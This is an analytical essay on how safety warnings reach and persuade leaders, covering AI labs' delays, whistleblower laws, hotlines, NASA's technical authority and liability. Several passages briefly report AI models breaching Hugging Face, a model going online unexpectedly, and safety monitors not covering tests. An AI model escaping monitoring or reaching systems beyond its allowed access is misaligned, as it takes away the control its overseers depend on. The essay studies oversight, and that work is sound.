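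Both staff and leaders may have been reacting to the same events. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and the Hugging Face breach could have been catastrophic with more capable models. He doesn't list staff pressure, but a chief executive has little reason to admit giving way to it, so the omission doesn't show that it played no part. Still, the reasons he gives are the same ones that alarmed the staff. Coxon also said that incidents like the breach had increased his fears. Staff and leaders would have reacted to a common cause this strong at about the same time even if they had never spoken to each other.

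Amodei's account suggests that staff have influence. In the November essay, he describes instructing new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. If losing a few candidates can change a rival's policy, the prospect of losing senior researchers ought to influence Anthropic. The appeals probably made a slowdown easier to choose and harder to abandon, but no public evidence shows that leaders would have decided differently without them.

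The evidence is even thinner for the November delay. Amodei said the aim was to meet a higher standard, and that neither a security incident nor any credible concern about one had prompted the delay (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, Anthropic had disclosed in its share filing of 26 October that it had recently chosen to delay such training for more than a month. So the company decided at least a month before the announcement, which means the November reports of a rift can't have caused the delay, though the September appeals could have.

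The delay itself may not slow AI by much, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of six weeks, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones should matter more. If the company kept this up throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, then in the model, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would come about four weeks later.

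These estimates measure only speed, which was not Amodei's only concern. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. If these changes make the next model safer to train, the six weeks will have been useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether training has become safer.

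### Are the warnings exaggerated?

Many people think both the staff and their leaders are exaggerating. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs the chips that AI runs on, calls talk of extinction "doomsday narratives". David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, says companies should manage the risks themselves and that the warnings are turning into a panic. President Trump has called the worries a hoax. Other critics suspect a commercial motive, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful enough to justify a high share price and regulation could protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors.

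Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule for the training it delayed, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough to resume. The company kept releasing products as usual, including two models ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a disaster, but it's unclear how much of the rise had to do with Amodei's essay, because an index provider was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them.

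The complaint about verification is fair, and some people who take the danger seriously share it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that slowing down should be predictable and verifiable instead of depending on each company's decisions. But the complaint doesn't show that the danger is unreal, because a company can profit from a warning whether or not it is true.

Coxon had anticipated the charge of hype, writing that the warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives and senior researchers tend to sound calmer in the press than in private. Axios reporters, who had talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months, also found them increasingly frightened. This counts against the idea that the fear is a performance for investors. Hype also doesn't explain why Coxon would resign, or why employees would ask for a pause that could reduce the value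 of their own shares. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development, a result that a company would be unlikely to seek through marketing.

Staff who sincerely believe their warnings can still be wrong. People who expect AI to become extremely powerful are more likely to join these companies, and once there they talk to each other in the same group chats, so a thousand signatures from them are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgements. The sceptics have interests too, most obviously Huang, whose customers would buy fewer chips during a pause. Either side's motives are a poor guide to whether it is right about AI.

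No one can check Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, and Axios concedes that such warnings are impossible to validate. His statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for controlling much smarter AI is easier to examine. Outside reviewers can ask to see a plan and judge it, as METR judged the August risk report. The two OpenAI employees' e-mails were easier still to check, because an executive could have found out in an afternoon whether the monitors were running on the tests.

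## Which measures help warnings arrive, and which help them be believed?

A measure that fixes one kind of failure may do nothing for another. A better reporting line wouldn't have helped the two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring, because they had already reached top executives. It might have helped the team that saw a model going online in May, because the people who handled the incident in July didn't know what that team had seen. Most large companies already have a hotline to help warnings reach the right people.

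### Do hotlines work?

A hotline is a phone number, web form or email address that lets employees report a concern without going through their supervisor. Since 2002, US law has required listed companies to accept anonymous complaints about their accounting. Soltes (2020) tested hotlines for *Paper Versus Practice* by sending invented inquiries about bribery, delayed invoices, harassment and discrimination to nearly 250 companies. One company in five had an obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong website. About 10% didn't respond promptly.

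Some of the obstacles undermined anonymity. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), an earlier version of the study, describes an employee who answered an anonymous line, said it was a wrong number, and then used caller ID to ring back and offer to take an "anonymous" report. Another company accepted anonymous e-mails only from its own staff accounts. The code of conduct discouraged anonymity at 13% of companies, and this was more common at those likely to have weak financial controls.

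Even so, hotlines seem more likely to get a warning through than a long chain of managers. If any report that meets an obstacle is lost, a hotline report has a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9) of getting in and receiving a prompt answer. In the earlier example, a sound warning had a 33% chance of passing five levels of managers. An engineer who used both routes would have an 81% chance of getting through on at least one, if the routes fail independently.

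But a hotline delivers the warning to whoever staffs it, who is rarely a decision-maker such as a launch director. Soltes's inquiries show how much the response then depends on who reads the warning. In the bribery inquiry, a city council member who might later vote on the company's zoning had asked to use its car park for his child's school. Forty-six companies gave a definite answer without asking for more details, and they split almost evenly between yes and no. When asked about delayed invoices, some companies called the delay a form of fraud, while others considered it ordinary cash management. Compliance offices that disagree this much about everyday business conduct are unlikely to agree about technical warnings, such as two battery failures in twelve tests.

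Companies treated the invoices as serious in 18% of replies signed by a named person, compared with 4% of unsigned replies. Having to sign may make people more careful, or companies may pass serious reports to people who sign their letters.

A prompt reply also doesn't mean anyone investigated. Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, a security company, who found more than seven hotline calls over two years that could have exposed a single theft scheme, but nobody had followed them up properly. The scheme cost ADT more than $100,000, and the manager thought acting on the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000.

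Larger studies suggest that companies benefit from hearing more from their staff. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from over 1,000 listed US companies and found that those with more reports had fewer and smaller fines and major lawsuits. According to their summary of an earlier version, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a company whose use of its system was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average company and one that outranks five in six) had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

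This doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. The companies with active systems were also older and more profitable, and companies with weak governance used their systems less. A well-run company may both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. Stubben and Welch point out that if a high number of reports merely meant that a company had many problems, companies with more reports should have faced more lawsuits, but they faced fewer. So few reports shouldn't reassure a board. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), a laboratory study, adds that a reporting system can give a false impression of compliance in a company where misconduct is common.

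None of this research studied warnings of catastrophe, which may need a much faster answer than complaints about harassment. Rodney Rocha asked for pictures of Columbia's wing 11 days before the shuttle broke up. Soltes counted a company as unresponsive only after two weeks without a reply, so a hotline that took 12 days to answer Rocha would have counted as responsive even though the shuttle had already broken up.

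### A trial at four production sites

Chernov and colleagues tested a more ambitious approach at four sites of a large, unnamed industrial company. After several serious accidents, the company's main owner had replaced some of the senior managers and told the new ones that he would pay whatever it took to prevent another. The trial ran from December 2021 to October 2022 and involved 422 people, about 5% of the sites' workforce, from senior executives to shop-floor workers. The organisers picked people who ran the most dangerous equipment, so that minor complaints wouldn't overwhelm the executives.

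Everyone attended a day-long seminar, with separate sessions for senior managers, lower managers and workers. They studied accidents in their own industry in which people had hidden a danger, and watched a video in which the senior vice-president promised that nobody would suffer for reporting a critical risk. They also answered anonymous surveys and described problems at their own site. After each seminar the project leader emailed the critical problems directly to the senior vice-president and sent the lesser ones the next day.

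The participants revealed seven critical risks and 104 other problems. In two of the seven cases, even the site's director had not known about the risk. Senior managers dealt with all seven quickly, and the organisers believe this prevented serious accidents.

One executive's bad reaction undid some of this. A lower manager had reported the most serious of the seven risks straight to the senior vice-president, as the seminar had taught him to. The executive who came to inspect it hadn't attended a seminar, and he publicly criticised the manager for not doing his job. The head of the plant later thanked the manager but kept making excuses to refuse further seminars. He eventually explained that they would only uncover more problems and expose his staff to more blame. A promise from top management evidently protects people only if every executive they deal with keeps it.

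Cost also limited the trial. More than six months after it began, about 25 serious problems remained unsolved, many because fixing them would have required expensive changes to the whole company. The organisers advise against starting such a project where the owners won't pay for repairs, because employees who see nothing happen will go back to keeping quiet.

The trial had no comparison sites, so nobody knows how many of the seven risks would have come to light anyway. The people who designed it also judged its success, and the owner, shaken by recent accidents, was unusually receptive to warnings. Still, these limitations do not easily explain the two site directors' ignorance. The company already had managers, safety staff and inspections, yet within months it learned of dangers that those directors had missed.

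At Thiokol, seminars like these might have given Robert Ebeling "the right people" to tell about the O-rings. They would have helped Boisjoly less, because he had already told a vice-president and got a team, but not the resources it needed.

### What AI employees asked for, and what the law gives them

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns and that whistleblower laws, which mostly protect people who report crimes, didn't cover dangers that weren't yet illegal. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to promise never to criticise OpenAI, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its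 First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The letter asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, or that punish it by taking away pay people have already earned;
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert body;
- let current and former staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
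- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Some AI companies have adopted some of these measures. In its October 2024 safety framework, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the framework, a route to the board if the report concerned the executive in charge of the framework, and no contracts that would discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets any employee report a suspected breach through the company's policy on raising concerns. But these promises mostly cover breaches of the company's rules, so they may not help an employee who thinks the rules themselves are too weak. A company can also withdraw a promise when it becomes inconvenient.

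California's SB 53 makes some of the promises compulsory. Its strictest rules, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), apply to companies that train the largest models and have revenues above $500 million. Such a company must give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It must give the person who made the report monthly updates on what it has found and done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

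The monthly update addresses a common reason people stay silent, the belief that speaking up changes nothing. The quarterly report makes it harder for a chief executive to keep a warning from the board, as Helen Toner said Altman had done with information about safety. If OpenAI's two employees had used such a channel months before the Hugging Face breach, the directors would probably have seen their warning in time. The alert of 27 June came only two weeks before the models got in, so a quarterly report could easily have come too late to pass it on.

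SB 53 also shifts the burden of proof to the company once a dismissed employee shows that their warning probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. OceanGate would have struggled under this rule, since it fired David Lochridge four days after the meeting about his report. But a court victory for Lochridge wouldn't have made Stockton Rush, the chief executive, believe his warning.

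SB 53 leaves many people unprotected, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. It doesn't cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. The harm an employee fears must also come from a single incident of certain kinds and affect more than 50 people or exceed a billion dollars, so an employee who expects 49 deaths, or hundreds across separate accidents, might not be protected. Someone who honestly suspects a danger may use the anonymous channel, but if the company identifies and punishes them, the law protects them only if they had "reasonable cause" for the suspicion. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although the employee can also sue.

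Such strict conditions are a particular problem for warnings of catastrophe, which usually start as a suspicion that nobody has quantified. The rocket engineer didn't know whether the battery's failure rate was 2% or 48%.

| | Whom it protects | What they can report | What it requires of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees who work on safety risks; other employees when they report a breach of the law | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law | An anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors (largest companies only) |
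| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Breaches of the law and dangers to the public, even to one person | No retaliation |
| EU directive of 2019 | Employees, contractors and others who work with the organisation | Breaches of EU law in many fields | An internal channel and a reply within three months |
| US federal bill (not passed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security flaws, breaches of federal law and specific dangers to the public | No retaliation |

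The EU's whistleblower directive requires any organisation with 50 or more staff to have a reporting channel, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre. Since August 2026 the directive has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. But like most whistleblower laws, it gives little help to someone who fears a danger that doesn't involve breaking a rule.

The US federal bill would fill that gap, because it protects anyone who reasonably believes there is a "substantial and specific" danger. Sayidali and colleagues note that government employees have had this protection for decades. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it without a formal vote in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and Senator Chris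 Coons have also proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither passes before the new Congress meets in January, supporters will have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers.

Congress could also weaken the existing protections. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), a package of House bills would, for three years, override state laws on how companies build AI models, and one sponsor's office says these include SB 53, California's safety law. It's unclear whether SB 53's rules on internal reporting would survive.

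### Agreeing on the evidence beforehand

These laws can get a warning to the board but can't make the board believe it. A warning is harder to disbelieve if the organization decides what evidence will count before anyone has the result, as AI companies do with capability thresholds.

Suppose the launch director had agreed a year earlier to postpone whenever two or more of twelve batteries fail the shaking test. If the true failure rate is 2%, as the director believes, this rule would delay the launch needlessly 2% of the time. If the rate is 17%, as the engineer believes, the rule would catch the problem 63% of the time. Someone who finds 63% too low could propose postponing after a single failure, which would catch the problem 89% of the time but cause needless delays 22% of the time. People can discuss this tradeoff calmly while no launch is at stake. Once two batteries have failed, the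 director can no longer blame the test rig without explaining why that objection didn't come up before.

A threshold can also settle who has to prove what, as it did when OpenAI restricted Astra without proof that the model was dangerous.

Whoever sets a threshold can move it, and SB 53 only partly addresses this problem. A large company must follow its own safety framework, but it may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In principle, a company could get an alarming result, raise the threshold the next day and explain the change weeks later. If it ignored the framework instead, it would face a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, which even the smallest company covered by these rules earns in about 18 hours.

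NASA's history suggests this worry is realistic. Before Challenger, Lawrence Mulloy repeatedly waived the launch constraint on the seals, and he explained away the motor's temperature limit when Allan McDonald invoked it. In both cases, the person responsible for launching on time also decided what the rule required.

Companies need to correct badly written thresholds. If changes applied only to models they hadn't yet tested, they could still make these corrections, but most of the temptation to loosen a threshold after a model crosses it would be gone. They could also give the power to grant exceptions to someone who doesn't have to meet the deadline.

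### NASA's technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended the second solution in 2003. It wanted NASA to create an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's safety requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA first gave the job to its chief engineer, and later divided it among engineering, safety and medical officials, who can take disagreements to NASA's top leaders without going through programme managers.

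Such an authority would have changed several steps in the two shuttle disasters. Mulloy couldn't have waived the launch constraint on his own. Rocha could have taken his request for pictures to an official with the power to make it a formal requirement. Linda Ham had looked for such a requirement and found none.

The new arrangement faced a test in June 2006, when NASA was preparing to launch the shuttle Discovery. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both voted against launching because foam could still come off part of the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait on the International Space Station for a rescue, so the launch endangered the vehicle more than the people in it. Scolese and O'Connor accepted this and didn't try to block the launch, and Discovery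 returned safely.

Griffin may or may not have been right, but this was a much better way to decide than the one NASA used in 1986. Officials whose job was to raise such objections did so, and Griffin had to explain publicly why he was going ahead. The authority had ensured that the objection reached the person who could stop the launch, and it left the final judgement about priorities to him.

It is harder to say whether the authority made the shuttle safer. All 22 flights after Columbia returned safely, but NASA had lost only two shuttles in its first 113 flights. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was already about 68%. NASA also redesigned the tank and began inspecting the heat shield in orbit, so even a longer record wouldn't show what the authority contributed.

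AI companies have nothing quite like it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can make recommendations but has no veto, and its members lead other parts of the company. Saachi Jain's role in holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is perhaps the closest parallel, although it's unclear whether she could have stopped the release if Altman had wanted to go ahead.

### Evaluators inside the company

Some AI companies have instead begun to give outsiders internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have roughly the same access as employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish.

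A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI described agreements with four organisations that test or study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Embedded evaluators could help with all three kinds of failure. Employees who don't trust their managers would have someone else to talk to. Leaders may find evaluators more credible than their own staff, since evaluators are there to report problems and don't compete with anyone for promotion. Unlike Israel's devil's-advocate unit, evaluators have no duty to disagree, so their objections are harder to dismiss as routine. Leaders who might put a deadline ahead of a warning would know that the public could find out. If an evaluator had asked OpenAI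 in the spring of 2026 whether its monitors covered the tests that led to the breach, executives would have had to give their answer to someone who could publish it.

Limits on publication matter because they affect the strongest evidence. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, so the public had to take METR's word for the conclusions, much as it would otherwise have had to take Anthropic's. Redactions matter less inside the company, where directors could read the full report if the company let them.

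Delaying an evaluator's findings can matter as much as redacting them. If an evaluator discovers a danger two weeks before a release but has to wait a month to publish, they can influence the release only by persuading the company. An agreed scope can also lead evaluators to miss dangers. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 11 months on platforms that its Risk Report hadn't treated as a source of danger. Evaluators whose scope followed that report would have had no reason to check those platforms.

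The comparison with bank examiners also overstates METR's independence. Bank examiners work for a government that can fine a bank or restrict its business whether or not the bank likes them, while METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften a warning, like the advisers in Stephen Morris's model who hold back now so that leaders will listen later. Both arrangements are only weeks old, so there is no evidence yet on how often embedded evaluators soften warnings or whether leaders believe these evaluators more than their own staff.

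### When leaders believe the warning and go ahead anyway

When a leader accepts a warning but has other priorities, somebody has to make going ahead less attractive or take the decision away from the leader, rather than provide more evidence.

Liability is meant to help warnings reach leaders, but it can backfire if it depends on what leaders knew. Suppose there's a 2% chance that a fault will cause damage of 1,000, and repairing it costs 10. If a court makes the company pay only when its leaders had received a warning, a company whose leaders never hear of the fault pays nothing. Once they hear of it, the company must either spend 10 on the repair or expect to pay 20 in damages on average. The warning therefore costs the company at least 10, so its leaders would rather not receive it. More than a quarter of the executives in Chernov and colleagues' study said that senior managers avoid knowing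 about risks for this kind of reason.

If the company has to pay whether or not its leaders knew, the incentive reverses. Their ignorance now costs the company 20 on average, and a warning lets them cut that to 10, so they have a reason to pay for hotlines, seminars and honest engineers.

Even this stricter rule fails for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. If the company in the example is worth only 300, its expected payment falls to 6, less than the repair would cost. Compulsory insurance could help, since the insurer would want to know about warnings before setting a price. Chernov and colleagues discuss a voluntary version, in which companies tell insurers about their critical risks in return for lower premiums.

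Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a draft US House bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers for damages. The outcome of such lawsuits can be uncertain. In the TEPCO shareholders' case, a higher court overturned the whole award.

A regulator with the power to stop work can act on a warning before any harm occurs. LawAI says California's regulators have no clear power to make an AI company change course after a warning. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The word "imminent" could exclude many serious dangers. A tsunami with a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year is never imminent, and a fire under a bomber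 in North Dakota was not imminent before it started.

The federal government has already acted without such a law. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public use. It lifted the controls later that month. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that members of both parties questioned whether the order was legal. The use of improvised powers like this depends on what a few officials believe at the time.

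Stan Spray and Robert Peurifoy might have gained the most from a regulator. An outside authority with the power to take the SRAM off alert would not have lost money or readiness by doing so, as the armed services would have. But a regulator also has to receive the warning. Giving the Coast Guard more power to stop OceanGate's dives would not have helped, because Lochridge's complaint never reached it.

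A company's board can act faster than a regulator and already has the right to see everything. But when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in 2023, the staff's revolt showed that the board had less power over him than it seemed to. Dismissing a chief executive is a poor way to respond to a warning, because people then argue about the executive instead of the danger, and employees with valuable shares may take the executive's side.

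Boards may find narrower powers, such as delaying a release or ordering another test, easier to use because they don't require winning a fight over who runs the company. Anthropic's board has such powers to some extent through its veto. At OceanGate in January 2018, the power to order a test would have been enough if the directors had believed Lochridge, because he was asking the company to test the hull, not to replace Rush.
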